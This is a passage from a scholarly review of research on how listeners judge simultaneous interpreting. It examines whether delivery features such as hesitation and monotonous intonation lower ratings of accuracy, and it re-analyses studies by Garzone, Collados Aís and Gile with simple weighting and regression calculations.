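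Rating questionnaires may cause part of the effect by drawing attention to features that listeners might otherwise ignore. Rǒzić found in 2004 that people who had called accent unimportant still reacted to it in their ratings, and suggested that this was partly because the questionnaire asked specifically about accent. The objection applies to most of these experiments, because nearly all of them give listeners a list that includes voice, intonation or fluency. It is weaker where the affected score is accuracy, since a question about fluency gives listeners no obvious reason to mark accuracy down.

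### Garzone's two tapes

Garzone's 2003 pilot study shows most clearly how judgments of delivery spread to judgments of content. Her listeners were eight doctors and eight other professionals, mostly engineers. They first rated the importance of four criteria from 1 to 10. Two criteria concerned content (fidelity to the original and coherence) and two concerned delivery (fluency and a pleasant voice). The listeners then heard two interpretations of the same text and scored each on the same criteria.

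Tape A was a correct interpretation in a pleasant, fluent voice. Another interpreter re-recorded it as Tape B, improving the rendering of the original speech but adding hesitations and somewhat erratic intonation. De Gregoris gives these averages for all 16 listeners.

| Criterion | Stated importance | Tape A | Tape B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 8.93 | 8.62 | 5.36 | −3.26 |
| Coherence | 8.68 | 8.99 | 5.57 | −3.42 |
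| Pleasant voice | 6.18 | 8.18 | 5.99 | −2.19 |
| Fluency | 5.87 | 8.61 | 4.37 | −4.24 |

(The coherence score for Tape B is probably a misprint. The doctors gave 6.00 and the others 5.50, which averages 5.75.)

Listeners' fluency ratings fell most, as they should have. But their fidelity ratings also fell by more than three points, although the interpretation on Tape B was, if anything, more faithful. By Italian school standards, where 6 is a pass, Tape A's fidelity mark was very good and Tape B's was a fail. Both groups lowered their fidelity ratings, the doctors from 8.50 to 5.62 and the other listeners from 8.75 to 5.12.

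Garzone did not ask for an overall rating. One way to estimate what the hesitant delivery cost is to assume that the listeners meant what they said about importance, and to use those answers as weights:

index = Σ wₖxₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the stated importance of criterion k and xₖ is its score on the tape. The index is a new calculation from Garzone's averages and not a result of hers. The four weights add up to 29.66. For Tape A this gives

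(8.93 × 8.62 + 8.68 × 8.99 + 6.18 × 8.18 + 5.87 × 8.61) / 29.66 = 8.63

and the same sum for Tape B gives 5.36, or 5.41 with the corrected coherence score. The listeners' own priorities, applied to their own scores, put the hesitant interpreter 3.3 points behind.

If the hesitations had lowered only the two delivery scores, voice and fluency, and left fidelity and coherence at their Tape A levels, the index for Tape B would have been 7.34. The lower delivery scores therefore account for about 1.3 of the 3.3-point difference, and lower content scores account for the other 2.0.

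Coherence arguably doesn't belong in that 2.0 points. Hesitations may make a sentence harder to follow as part of a connected argument, in which case the listeners were right to lower the score. The drop in fidelity is the clearer anomaly, because hesitations don't change what the interpreter conveys. That drop alone accounts for about 1.0 of the 3.3 points.

Changing the weights makes little difference. If all four criteria count equally, the index falls from 8.60 to 5.32. If a listener gave no weight to voice and fluency, it would fall from 8.80 to 5.46. That listener could sincerely say that only content matters, judge strictly by content, and still rate the hesitant interpreter more than three points lower.

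Garzone offered two explanations. The listeners may have found Tape B hard to follow, or the delivery may have made the interpreter seem unreliable. According to García Becerra, Garzone concluded that users are not suitable judges of an interpretation, that the interpreter alone must guarantee its quality, and that listeners will trust the interpreter only if the delivery is good.

Sixteen people are too few to support conclusions that broad, and the design has other faults. A different interpreter recorded Tape B, so the listeners may have reacted to her and not only to the hesitations. The wording also differed. Each listener heard both tapes, and the contrast probably made the worse one sound even worse. Only Garzone's own judgment supports the claim that Tape B was as faithful as Tape A. The drop of three points on a ten-point scale appeared in both professional groups and is too large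 to dismiss as a quirk of one or two listeners. But the study doesn't justify applying the drop's exact size, or its division into 1.3 and 2.0, to other audiences.

### Whether delivery matters only when it is bad

Listeners may not know why they disliked what they heard. In an unpublished 2005 dissertation that De Gregoris reviews, Catana had three groups of ten interpreting students rate different recordings of an interpretation from Spanish into Italian. Those who heard a monotonous reading gave lower scores for overall quality and for the interpreter's professionalism and credibility. Asked what had influenced them most, they named fluency and correct terminology first, then style, even though they had marked the intonation as monotonous elsewhere on the questionnaire. The reader of the monotonous version was not an interpreter and had a different voice from the reader of the other versions,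 so something besides intonation may have lowered the scores.

Listeners in the 2009 focus groups were more aware of the problem. They talked spontaneously about the content after hearing the control interpretation, but after the monotonous one they talked about the intonation and skipped aspects of the content. García Becerra takes such findings as a sign that delivery must meet a minimum standard before listeners consider anything else.

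If delivery is a minimum standard, an interpreter gains a great deal by going from painful to acceptable and very little by going from acceptable to excellent, unlike with an ordinary item in a weighted sum. Much of what people say in surveys would also still hold. Someone who ranks fluency fifth is probably imagining a competent professional, and among competent professionals accuracy may well matter most to her. Her answer would be misleading only when her interpreter is hard to listen to.

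Most of the experiments cannot test this idea because they compare one normal delivery with one that the researchers made worse, and two points cannot show whether ratings fall steadily as delivery worsens. Pradas Macías compared three levels of silence, the control and two amounts of added pauses, but the differences she found were too small to show whether ratings drop steadily or only once the pauses become unbearable. She also asked whether good delivery can raise an interpreter's ratings or whether only defects have an effect. A 2025 experiment offers a little evidence on improvement. Twelve judges rated the English speech of 25 trainee interpreters, first as recorded and a month later with the silent pauses edited out. Fluency ratings rose by 0.71 on a nine-point scale, while comprehensibility ratings rose by only 0.10, which was not significant. But the trainees were speaking spontaneously,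 not interpreting, so the judges had no fidelity to assess.

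## The case that stated criteria and ratings measure different things

On a third view, questionnaires and ratings measure different things. Kurz's view and the delivery view both assume they measure the same thing, so one must be wrong if they disagree. But a delegate may be right that fidelity matters most to her and still have good reason to give a hesitant interpreter a low mark. Researchers have suggested several explanations for this, which don't all predict the same results.

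### When nearly every interpreter is accurate

If most interpreters at a congress are competent, fidelity can have little influence on the ratings, even among people who value it above everything else. Suppose an audience's overall ratings follow the weighted sum described earlier, with a weight of 4 for fidelity and 1 for voice. Fidelity scores hardly vary and have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of only 0.1. Voice scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the two vary independently, each adds its squared weight times its squared spread to the variance of the overall ratings:

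fidelity: 4² × 0.1² = 0.16

voice: 1² × 1² = 1

Voice then accounts for 86 percent of the variance (1 / 1.16). The overall ratings correlate at 0.93 with voice and 0.37 with fidelity, so a researcher looking at the correlations would conclude that the audience had misreported what it values. Yet losing a point on fidelity, which rarely happens, would lower an interpreter's rating four times as much as losing a point on voice, just as the audience said.

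A regression should still recover the weight of 4 on average, because a narrow range doesn't change how much each point is worth, but the estimate would be much less precise. Other things being equal, the margin of error on fidelity's weight would be ten times the margin on voice's, and in a study with a few dozen listeners the estimate for fidelity could easily come out near zero.

The marks from Gile's ophthalmologists varied more for voice and delivery than for fidelity. On a scale from 1 to 5, the percentages that De Gregoris reproduces give a variance of about 0.82 for voice and delivery and 0.40 for fidelity, so voice should explain more of the variation in overall ratings unless fidelity has at least 1.4 times as much weight. But six of the 18 French-speaking delegates gave voice and delivery the lowest marks, and this had no visible effect on the ratings of general quality. The voice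 marks seem to have varied enough to affect the overall ratings without doing so, as one would expect if these listeners really didn't care much about voice.

Some qualities may affect a judgment only when they are missing. In a 2006 thesis that De Gregoris reviews, Soler Caamaño transcribed the deliberations of an examination board for a medical interpreting course and found 67 points in the examiners' comments. The examiners raised 13 of these only as criticism, including wrong figures, unfinished sentences and breathing that conveyed stress. Fidelity to the content, however, came up only as praise, so the examiners apparently did not take it for granted in students.

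If the range argument is right, fidelity will dominate the ratings once it varies enough. In the example above, raising its standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise its contribution from 0.16 to 4, four times that of voice. Collados Aís created such variation in 1998 by putting errors of meaning into one of the videos. De Gregoris (2016) reports in *A Proposal for an Assessment of Voice Quality* that the errors did not significantly lower the overall ratings, while the monotonous intonation did. The listeners probably did not notice the errors, so fidelity as they perceived it still hardly varied. In that case, the range is narrow because of what listeners can detect rather than because interpreters are competent. A narrow range also cannot explain why listeners give identical words a lower mark for accuracy when the delivery is worse.

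### Judging fidelity by its audible signs

The lens model may explain that. The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised it, and Kenneth Hammond applied it to human judgment in the 1950s. It describes how people infer a quality they can't observe directly from cues that are more or less reliable. An employer, for example, infers from an interview whether a candidate will do the job well. A conference delegate who doesn't know the speaker's language has to infer an interpreter's fidelity from hesitations, false starts, tone of voice and whether the sentences make sense.

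The model has two equations, one for the facts and one for the judge:

actual fidelity = Σ eⱼxⱼ + error

perceived fidelity = Σ sⱼxⱼ + error

Here xⱼ is the strength of a cue, such as the number of false starts, eⱼ is how much that cue really indicates about fidelity, and sⱼ is how much the listener relies on it. If the two errors are unrelated, the correlation between perceived and actual fidelity is

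r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

G measures how well the listener's weighting of the cues matches their predictive value, Rₑ measures how well the cues predict actual fidelity, and Rₛ measures how consistently the listener applies her own rule. Rₑ sets the upper limit on her accuracy, so if audible cues predict fidelity at only 0.4, even a perfect listener's ratings cannot correlate with fidelity above 0.4.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks. (The published 2008 version counts 249.) People's judgments correlated with the facts at 0.55 on average. G averaged 0.81 and Rₛ 0.80, so people used the cues fairly sensibly, and the cues predicted the facts well, with an average Rₑ of 0.79. With the same G and Rₛ but an Rₑ of 0.4, the correlation would be 0.26.

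Hesitation may well be a poor cue to fidelity. The psycholinguist Frieda Goldman-Eisler studied pauses in simultaneous interpreting in the 1960s and, as De Gregoris reports, attributed any increase in them to interpreters replacing the structure of the speaker's sentence with a new one. An interpreter who pauses may therefore be recasting a German sentence into good Spanish, while one who never pauses may be following the German too closely. Delegates also have little chance to find out how good their cues are, because normally nobody tells them how the cues relate to fidelity or which interpretations were faithful. Karelaia and Hogarth found that accuracy averaged 0.60 in tasks that people could learn over repeated trials and 0.44 in the others. Being told how the cues related to the facts helped people learn, but there was no evidence that being told only the right answer helped.

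If listeners use delivery as a sign of fidelity, it should matter less to people who have better evidence of fidelity. Christodoulides and Lenglet (2014), as summarised by De Gregoris, found a result of this kind. Students of translation and of economics heard either a German–French simultaneous interpretation or the same interpreter reading a transcript of it aloud, which sounded more fluent. The translation students perceived the more fluent version as more accurate, while fluency influenced the economics students less. The researchers assumed this was because the economics students knew the subject better, but the translation students did better on the comprehension test, which makes that explanation less certain.

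Under the lens model, a listener can sincerely rank fidelity first and still mark Garzone's hesitant interpreter down on fidelity, because hesitation is part of the listener's evidence about fidelity. The listener's stated priorities concern qualities, while a researcher who counts pauses estimates weights for cues, so the two sets of priorities need not match. Chen and colleagues found something similar with AI assistants, where people's priorities predicted their ratings better when the researchers measured perceived qualities instead of features of the text.

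### The warm lecturer and the cold one

The lens model describes how people infer something they can't observe. The halo effect can also change how people judge things they can see or hear directly. For example, law teachers gave the Granada interpreter lower marks for fluency when the researchers had changed only the connectives, which have nothing to do with how smoothly someone speaks.

In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) distinguished a weak version of the effect from a strong one. In the weak version, people who like someone assume that the qualities they know nothing about are good too. In the strong version, liking changes their judgment even of qualities they have enough information to judge independently. To test the strong version, they showed each of 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan one of two seven-minute interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian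 who spoke English with a fairly strong French accent. In one interview he was warm and said that he enjoyed class discussion. In the other he was cold and said that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

The students liked the lecturer much more in the warm version, rating him 5.48 on an eight-point scale, against 3.18 in the cold version. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His accent appealed to about half of the first group and irritated the overwhelming majority of the second.

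The lecturer might have smiled more when playing the warm part, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. The check is convincing for what students could see, but it can't show whether his accent was also the same. The accent result, the one closest to interpreting, is therefore less secure than the others.

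A later experiment, *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, varied only what people believed about a lecturer. Those told he was warm rated him as a more effective teacher, more humorous and less irritable than those told he was cold did. Nisbett and Wilson also cite a 1974 study by Landy and Sigall, which is closer to interpreting because its subjects judged a piece of work. Male students gave an essay a higher mark when they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor.

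At least five of Gile's 23 delegates disliked the delivery to some degree but still gave fidelity a good mark. This is a counterexample to the halo effect, which should make ratings of different qualities rise and fall together. Perhaps the voice was not bad enough to annoy the delegates, or perhaps doctors at a specialist meeting could tell that the content made sense.

The halo effect doesn't fit the third view as well as a narrow range or inference from cues does. A listener who lowers the fidelity mark because she dislikes the interpreter has made a mistake, but her stated priority may still be correct. In that case, the questionnaire is a better guide to what she wants than the rating is.

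### How well people know their own weights

Nisbett and Wilson also asked some of the students whether liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of the 34 who answered said it had not. Another 56 answered the reverse question, whether these traits had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold lecturer said the traits had made them like him less, which got the direction of influence backwards. Many stuck to their answers when the experimenters questioned them further.

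But each student saw only one version of the lecturer, so they could not compare their reaction with how they would have reacted to the other. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that his accent and mannerisms may simply have been unattractive, in which case the students who saw the cold version were partly right.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and proposed that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On their account, people explain a judgment by drawing on a general theory of what ought to influence it, and the explanation is correct when the theory is correct. For interpreting, the respectable theory is that content matters and voice is a minor detail, and survey respondents say the same.

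Other psychologists have measured self-knowledge directly. They have someone judge many cases, such as job candidates described by several scores, and infer from the judgments how much weight the person gave each score. They then compare those weights with the ones the person reports. Chen and colleagues cite studies by Slovic and Lichtenstein in 1971 and by Reilly and Doherty in 1992, and conclude from this line of research that people have partial insight into their own weights, and that how much they show depends on how researchers measure it. They also cite Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, but its figures measure how well people's judgments match the facts, not whether people know their own weights.

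A recent and much larger test found greater self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, a person's reported weights correlated with those estimated from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without people who used only one attribute, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

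Morris and colleagues tested whether people had worked out their weights just by remembering their choices, as an observer could. They showed an observer all of a person's choices and offered money for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers guessed less accurately than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that those people had some inside knowledge. Decision scientists who predicted the results also underestimated how well people knew themselves.

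Differences in method may explain part of the difference from earlier studies. Morris and colleagues note that studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes, but only 40 percent of their own participants did. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking at one attribute. A researcher who fits a full weighted sum to someone who uses a shortcut may estimate the wrong weights and then blame the person for not recognising them. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) makes the general point that a mismatch can come from a fault in the statistics or in the way researchers ask people to describe their judgments. The article is a commentary on *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), a review in which Newell and Shanks criticise the evidence for such influences.

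These results don't apply directly to people listening to an interpreter. Morris's participants could see all nine attributes, so they did not have to infer any of them. Someone choosing interpreters from a sheet of scores such as "fidelity 9, fluency 4" might report how much weight she gave each criterion just as accurately. Listeners, however, have to judge fidelity themselves. They may know how much they care about it without knowing that a flat voice lowered their estimate of it, and Nisbett and Wilson's students seem to have missed an influence of this kind. Morris's participants also described choices they had just made, whereas respondents to an expectation survey answer questions about interpreting in general.

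### Preferences formed while answering

Studies of whether people know how they weigh their criteria assume that those weights already exist. The psychologist Paul Slovic challenged that assumption in 1995, arguing, in Chen and colleagues' summary, that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. The standard example uses two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the first bet but set a higher selling price on the second. Choosing makes people think about the odds, while pricing makes them think about the money, so it makes little sense to ask which answer is the mistake.

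A delegate who has never thought about interpreting may do much the same. She may put fidelity first when a questionnaire makes her think about what interpreting is for, but think about the voice after two hours of monotonous interpretation. Chen and colleagues also point to research linking psychological distance with more abstract thinking. By that reasoning, delegates should give content more weight in a questionnaire sent a month before a conference than in one handed out at the coffee break. People's answers should also shift with the wording, as they did when Kurz's respondents answered about completeness in English or German.

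Some earlier surveys provide a rough test of whether listening changes people's stated criteria, because they asked for ratings first. Participants in Mack and Cattaruzza's survey rated the interpretation they had heard before saying how important each criterion was, and terminology still ranked highest. De Gregoris reports that the film festival audiences also rated first and stated their priorities afterwards, and they still put the general content of the dialogue first. Delivery did not come first in either survey, but it may have become more important to people after listening, since neither study asked the same people beforehand. People asked what matters in general may also think about interpreting in general, even straight after listening.

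### Assessing an interpretation as a whole

If listeners form one overall impression and base their mark for each criterion on it, then marking the criteria separately requires distinctions they never made. De Gregoris therefore proposes assessing an interpretation as a gestalt, a term from German psychology for a whole that is more than the sum of its parts. Other researchers had suggested similar ideas, including Iglesias Fernández, who proposed in 2013 that listeners process criteria in clusters.

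The proposal draws on a model by the linguist Federico Albano Leoni, in which people take in spoken words or groups of words whole, without separating voice, syllables and prosody (the rhythm and intonation of speech). They use context and their knowledge of the world to understand what they hear. De Gregoris applies this model to interpreting on television, where the picture is also part of the impression. On this view, intonation is part of the meaning. An interpreter who translates an ironic remark word for word in a flat voice may leave the audience believing that the speaker was serious, and a listener who gives that interpretation a low mark for fidelity is not confusing form with content. Such problems may be common, since Shlesinger found in 1994 that simultaneous interpreters often stressed words in ways that did not fit the contrast in the sentence.

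It can be hard to judge one feature of interpreting alone. In a 1992 study by Ng, ten native Japanese speakers listened to student interpreters and later discussed the interpreters' use of speech levels, the Japanese forms that mark politeness and social standing. De Gregoris reports that even after a briefing with examples, the listeners had trouble isolating speech levels and tended to start talking about fluency.

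Listeners can sometimes judge criteria separately, however. In Collados Aís's experiment on listening order, flat intonation barely changed the accuracy score. A single overall mark would hide such a difference, and an interpreter who got a 5 would not know what to improve. Experiments could avoid this problem by changing one feature at a time and asking only for an overall rating, which would show how much the feature matters without a list of criteria drawing attention to it.

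### Telling the explanations apart

Together, these explanations can account for almost any result. If ratings follow stated priorities, that can be explained by listeners knowing what they value. If voice explains more of the ratings than fidelity does, the explanation can be that fidelity varied too little. If fidelity did vary but the ratings hardly changed, listeners may have relied on cues or, if they didn't need cues, been influenced by a halo effect. If their answers changed from one day to the next, they may have been constructing their preferences as they answered. A theory that combines all these explanations isn't worth much until someone tests each of them separately. Chen and colleagues similarly say that researchers rarely distinguish the rival explanations in work on stated priorities generally.

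Interpreting researchers could do so with fairly small changes to the experiments they already run.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | Insert errors that listeners can plainly detect | Overall ratings fall sharply |
| Inference from cues | Tell listeners that experts have checked the hesitant version and found it accurate | Hesitation no longer lowers the fidelity score |
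| Halo effect | Introduce the interpreter as unpleasant and leave the recording unchanged | The fidelity score falls |
| Limited self-knowledge | Ask listeners which features influenced them, and have observers guess | Listeners do no better than observers |
| Preferences formed while answering | Ask the same people for their priorities before and after listening | The order of priorities changes |

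We can't tell from Garzone's two tapes whether listeners took hesitation as evidence of inaccuracy or let a poor overall impression lower their fidelity ratings (a halo effect), since either would lower a hesitant interpreter's score. It would help to tell half the listeners that experts had confirmed both tapes were accurate. If those listeners still rated the hesitant interpreter three points lower for fidelity, they probably weren't using hesitation as evidence of inaccuracy.

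The view as a whole could also be wrong. Suppose listeners understand both languages, hear interpretations that differ widely in accuracy, and give each one a fidelity score that matches the researchers' error count. Suppose they also say before and after listening that fidelity matters most, but give the highest overall ratings to a pleasant voice they have marked as inaccurate. Of the explanations, only limited self-knowledge would remain, and the delivery view would be right that these listeners reward something other than what they ask for.

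## How large the mismatch is when the same people state criteria and rate

If Kurz's view is right, people's ratings of an interpretation should follow the priorities they state. If the delivery view is right, people should ask for accuracy but give higher ratings for fluency. The third view allows either result. Comparing a survey of one group with an experiment on another cannot show which view is right, because the two groups may want different things. A few researchers collected both stated criteria and ratings from the same people, and others collected ratings at real events, where the audience had come for the speeches.

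### Two surveys with the same six features

Vuorikoski's Finnish survey and Mack and Cattaruzza's Italian survey asked about the same six features. In Finland, 177 people answered yes or no to whether the interpretation they had heard had each feature, then ranked the features. Their seminars covered foster care, advertising and marketing, economic crime and European agricultural policy, according to an appendix by De Gregoris (2015). In Italy, participants rated each feature on a five-point scale, then said how important it was. Mack and Cattaruzza distributed questionnaires at 14 meetings but analysed only the five where they thought people depended most on the interpreters. Of the 75 people who answered at those five meetings, they included only the 58 Italians.

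De Gregoris gives both sets of results. The Finnish ranking figures add up to 100, so each one seems to be a feature's share of the total.

| Feature | Italy: importance | Italy: rating | Finland: share of ranking | Finland: said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed interpreter | 4.3 | 4.2 | 22.7% | 67% |
| Easy to follow | 4.1 | 4.2 | 19.7% | 85% |
| Accurate | 4.1 | 3.8 | 16.9% | 50% |
| Pleasant rhythm | 3.9 | 4.2 | 8.6% | 64% |
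| Fluent | 3.8 | 4.1 | 18.6% | 50% |
| Correct terminology | 4.5 | 3.8 | 13.5% | 60% |

The Italians rated terminology lower than the importance they had given it, and fluency higher. This does not necessarily mean that they asked for content and rewarded delivery, though summaries of this literature often come close to saying so. De Gregoris observes that people rate delivery higher after listening than they rated its importance, and he presents this alongside the experiments in which delivery affected other ratings, as if both showed the same thing.

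The gap for fluency, between 3.8 and 4.1, measures satisfaction, which is what Kurz wanted from such comparisons. We can't tell from it whether a less fluent interpreter would have received a lower overall mark.

Garzone's 16 listeners rated the first interpreter's fluency 2.7 points above the importance they had given fluency, and the second interpreter's 1.5 points below it. They had stated their priorities once, before hearing either tape, so the gap changed direction only because the second interpreter hesitated more.

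The Finnish results don't show the supposed pattern. Rhythm came last in the ranking, and 64 percent found it pleasant, but fluency came third and only half the audience said the interpretation was fluent. Half also called it accurate. Across the six features, the two Finnish columns correlate at about 0.20 and the two Italian ones at −0.45 (a new calculation from these averages). The Finnish interpreters may just have done better on the things their audience wanted, so the difference doesn't show that the Finns were better judges of their own priorities.

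### The same averages with opposite weights

An invented example shows why averages cannot reveal what listeners reward. Suppose four listeners all say that terminology matters more than fluency, and then mark an interpreter like this:

| Listener | Terminology | Fluency | Overall, case A | Overall, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

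In both cases, terminology averages 3.5, fluency 4.5 and the overall mark 3.5, so the satisfaction gaps are identical. In case A, the overall mark rises by one point for each point on terminology, and fluency makes no difference. In case B, the overall mark depends only on fluency. Only the listeners in case A reward what they asked for, and a researcher can see this only by keeping each person's marks together.

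The high mark for voice in Russo's 2005 review of film interpreting likewise doesn't show that voice weighed heavily in the audience's overall judgment. The review covers two surveys at Italian festivals, with 195 respondents in all. In one, by Guardini, professionals interpreted English-language films, and the audience marked general quality and its components on a four-point scale. Voice averaged 2.9, general quality 2.8, and style and fluency 2.5. De Gregoris cites the mark for voice as an especially clear case of delivery doing better in ratings than in stated preferences, but a component can score higher than the whole whatever its weight. The interpreting students in Guardini's audience gave voice 2.8 and general quality only 2.4, so a voice they liked did not guarantee a good general mark.

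People can also rate an interpretation higher overall than on any specific criterion. Doerflinger's survey for the European Union's interpreting service collected answers from 800 delegates and 700 interpreters at 80 conferences. Ninety-one percent found the interpretation satisfactory, but no more than 81 percent answered favourably on any of the five more specific questions, which covered matters such as terminology and voice.

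### What it would take to find the weights

A regression needs each listener's overall mark as well as their marks on the separate criteria. The six features on the Italian and Finnish questionnaires did not include an overall mark, so even the original forms would not be enough. Guardini's and Gile's original forms would be enough, if anyone still has them. If the same people also rated how important each criterion was, a researcher could repeat Chen and colleagues' test of whether people give more weight to what they say they care about.

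The number of listeners limits how precise such an estimate can be. The margin of error on one weight is roughly

margin = 2s / (d × √((n − 1)(1 − R²)))

Here s is the typical error in predicting the overall mark, d is the spread of the marks on that criterion, n is the number of listeners, and R² is the share of the variation in those marks that the other criteria predict. Suppose s is 0.5 points, d is 0.8 and R² is 0.5. The margin is then ±0.23 with 58 listeners. With 23 listeners it is ±0.38, which is too wide to distinguish a weight of 0.2 from one of 0.4.

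A halo effect makes this worse. If listeners mark all the criteria up or down together, so that R² is 0.9, the margin for 58 listeners grows to 0.52, and it is hard to tell from their overall marks which criterion mattered. The remedy is to have each listener rate several interpretations with different strengths and weaknesses, such as one that is accurate but flat and another that is lively but full of mistakes.

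García Becerra's thesis comes closest to an analysis of weights. As De Gregoris summarises it, university teachers, Facebook users and students of translation and interpreting each heard three interpretations. Many said their first impression had influenced their overall assessment, and the correlations suggested that this impression came from delivery. This is more useful than a satisfaction gap because it relates one judgment to another. But listeners may have described the interpreter more kindly because they liked the interpretation, and a correlation cannot show which judgment came first. The order of the recordings and the listeners' tiredness may also have affected their impressions.

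### Poor marks for voice and good marks overall

Gile (1990), in *L'évaluation de la qualité de l'interprétation par les délégués*, collected delegates' marks for the interpreting overall and for its components at a real ophthalmology conference. Poor marks for delivery had no visible effect on the overall mark. He did not ask the delegates what mattered to them, so his results can't show whether their ratings matched their stated criteria.

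Five of his 23 delegates spoke English, rated everything "very good" and presumably listened to different interpreters from the 18 French speakers. Pooling the two groups could make ratings of voice and general quality appear to rise together only because the English speakers rated everything higher. The percentages that De Gregoris reproduces let us calculate the French speakers' marks separately. Two of them rated the voice and delivery poor, five medium, ten good and one very good, an average of 3.6. Their marks averaged 4.2 for general quality and 4.1 for fidelity, with one person apparently skipping each of those questions.

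Seven of the 18 were unimpressed by the delivery, but only two marked the general quality as low as medium, which counts against the delivery view. With so few people, though, it is hard to conclude that voice had "no influence". Even if a regression on the French speakers' marks gave voice a weight of zero, the margin of error would be more than 0.4 either way, so a weight of 0.3 is quite possible. With that weight, a listener who took one point off for voice would often still give the same general mark, because the scale uses whole numbers. Gile's results make it unlikely that voice dominated these delegates' judgments, but it may have played some part. Downie notes that Gile himself admitted it was hard to draw conclusions from the results.

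### The same words in two intonations

Changing the intonation on purpose avoids some of these difficulties. Collados Aís did this in an experiment on listening order, first published in 2008 as *Evaluación de la calidad en interpretación simultánea*. Eighteen people at the University of Granada watched a German speech twice, once with a lively interpretation and once with a monotonous one that differed only in intonation. Half heard the lively version first. The table shows how many points higher the lively version scored on a five-point scale.

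| Item | Heard the lively version first | Heard the monotonous version first |
|---|---|---|
| Intonation | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| Pleasant voice | 2.11 | 0.23 |
| Overall | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| Cohesion | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 0.17 | 0 |
| Professionalism | 1.66 | 1.00 |
| Reliability | 1.00 | 1.23 |

(One of the figures for voice may be wrong. Collados Aís also writes that the lively version's voice score was the same in both groups and that no score for the monotonous version differed by more than 0.78 between them, which these two figures contradict.)

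Listeners rated the monotonous interpreter at least a point lower on reliability but about the same on accuracy. They apparently judged the accuracy of the interpretation separately from whether they would trust the interpreter.

The drop in the overall mark looks large for a criterion that people rank near the bottom. But intonation itself fell by more than three points out of a possible four, and even a minor criterion costs a lot when it collapses. Suppose the listeners counted accuracy and cohesion twice as heavily as intonation and voice. The monotonous version should then lose

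(2 × 0.17 + 2 × 0.44 + 2.11 + 3.11) / 6 = 1.07 points

in the group that heard the lively version first, and 0.70 in the other. The actual losses were 1.56 and 0.78. So the second group marked the monotonous interpreter down about as much as people who put content first would, and the first group by half a point more.

These listeners did not state their priorities in the experiment, and the two-to-one weighting is an assumption. Surveys usually rank intonation below accuracy without measuring how much less it should count in an overall mark. Still, the calculation suggests that a large penalty for monotony need not contradict a low stated priority for intonation.

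The excess in the first group probably comes from contrast. The lively version got the same overall mark whether people heard it first or second, but the monotonous one scored 0.78 points lower when it came second. A conference delegate would experience this contrast when a dull interpreter took over from a lively one.

Contrast also changed how listeners described the lively version. Those who heard it first called the interpreter's attitude neutral eight times, while those who heard it second never did and tended to hear interest or enthusiasm instead. They also rated her professionalism 0.44 points lower. Collados Aís suggests that some listeners may distrust an interpreter who seems too involved, since users have said they want a "ghost". This is only a possibility, because each group had about nine people.

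### Why accuracy hardly moved

Delivery affected content ratings far more in other studies than in the listening-order experiment. Collados Aís found such an effect in 1998 with the same pair of versions, and Garzone's listeners took 0.77 points off fidelity for every point they took off fluency. In the listening-order experiment, listeners in one group took 0.05 points off accuracy for every point they took off intonation, and those in the other group took off none.

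Listeners gave the monotonous version only 1.33 or 1.44 for intonation, a worse score for its scale than the 4.37 out of 10 that Garzone's listeners gave the second tape for fluency. A weak manipulation therefore does not explain the result. The kind of fault may matter more than its size. Hesitation suggests that an interpreter is struggling with the content, whereas a flat voice may only suggest boredom. This would explain the difference from Garzone's result, but not from the 1998 result, which also involved intonation.

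The listeners' training could have helped them separate content from delivery. Ten were philologists who taught at the translation and interpreting faculty, and eight were final-year students specialising in conference interpreting. But in 1998, monotony also influenced raters who were professional interpreters. In the later study with four recordings, Collados Aís also recruited five political scientists who regularly used interpreting, and they gave better accuracy marks where they liked the intonation better. However, two of those recordings were real interpretations from the European Parliament, which could have differed in accuracy.

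The six specialists who rated 30 Parliament interpretations also scored monotonous ones lower for accuracy. They gave the five most monotonous 2.83 and the five least monotonous 3.97. They may have been right, since an overloaded interpreter can both lose track of the speech and speak in a monotone.

Eighteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If the difference between each listener's accuracy scores for the two versions had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 0.4, so the true effect could be as large as half a point. An effect near Garzone's, about 1.4 points on this scale, is unlikely.

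The experiment's design may be a better explanation. Each listener heard the same words twice in one session, and anyone who noticed had good reason to give both versions the same mark for accuracy. Comparing only the first version each group heard avoids this problem. Judging by the scores Collados Aís reports, the lively version then leads by 0.2 to 0.5 points on accuracy, compared with 0.78 overall. If each of the 1998 raters was given only one version, they could not have noticed that the words were the same. A larger experiment in which nobody hears the same text twice could show whether the small spread is real.

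### Asking about intonation alone

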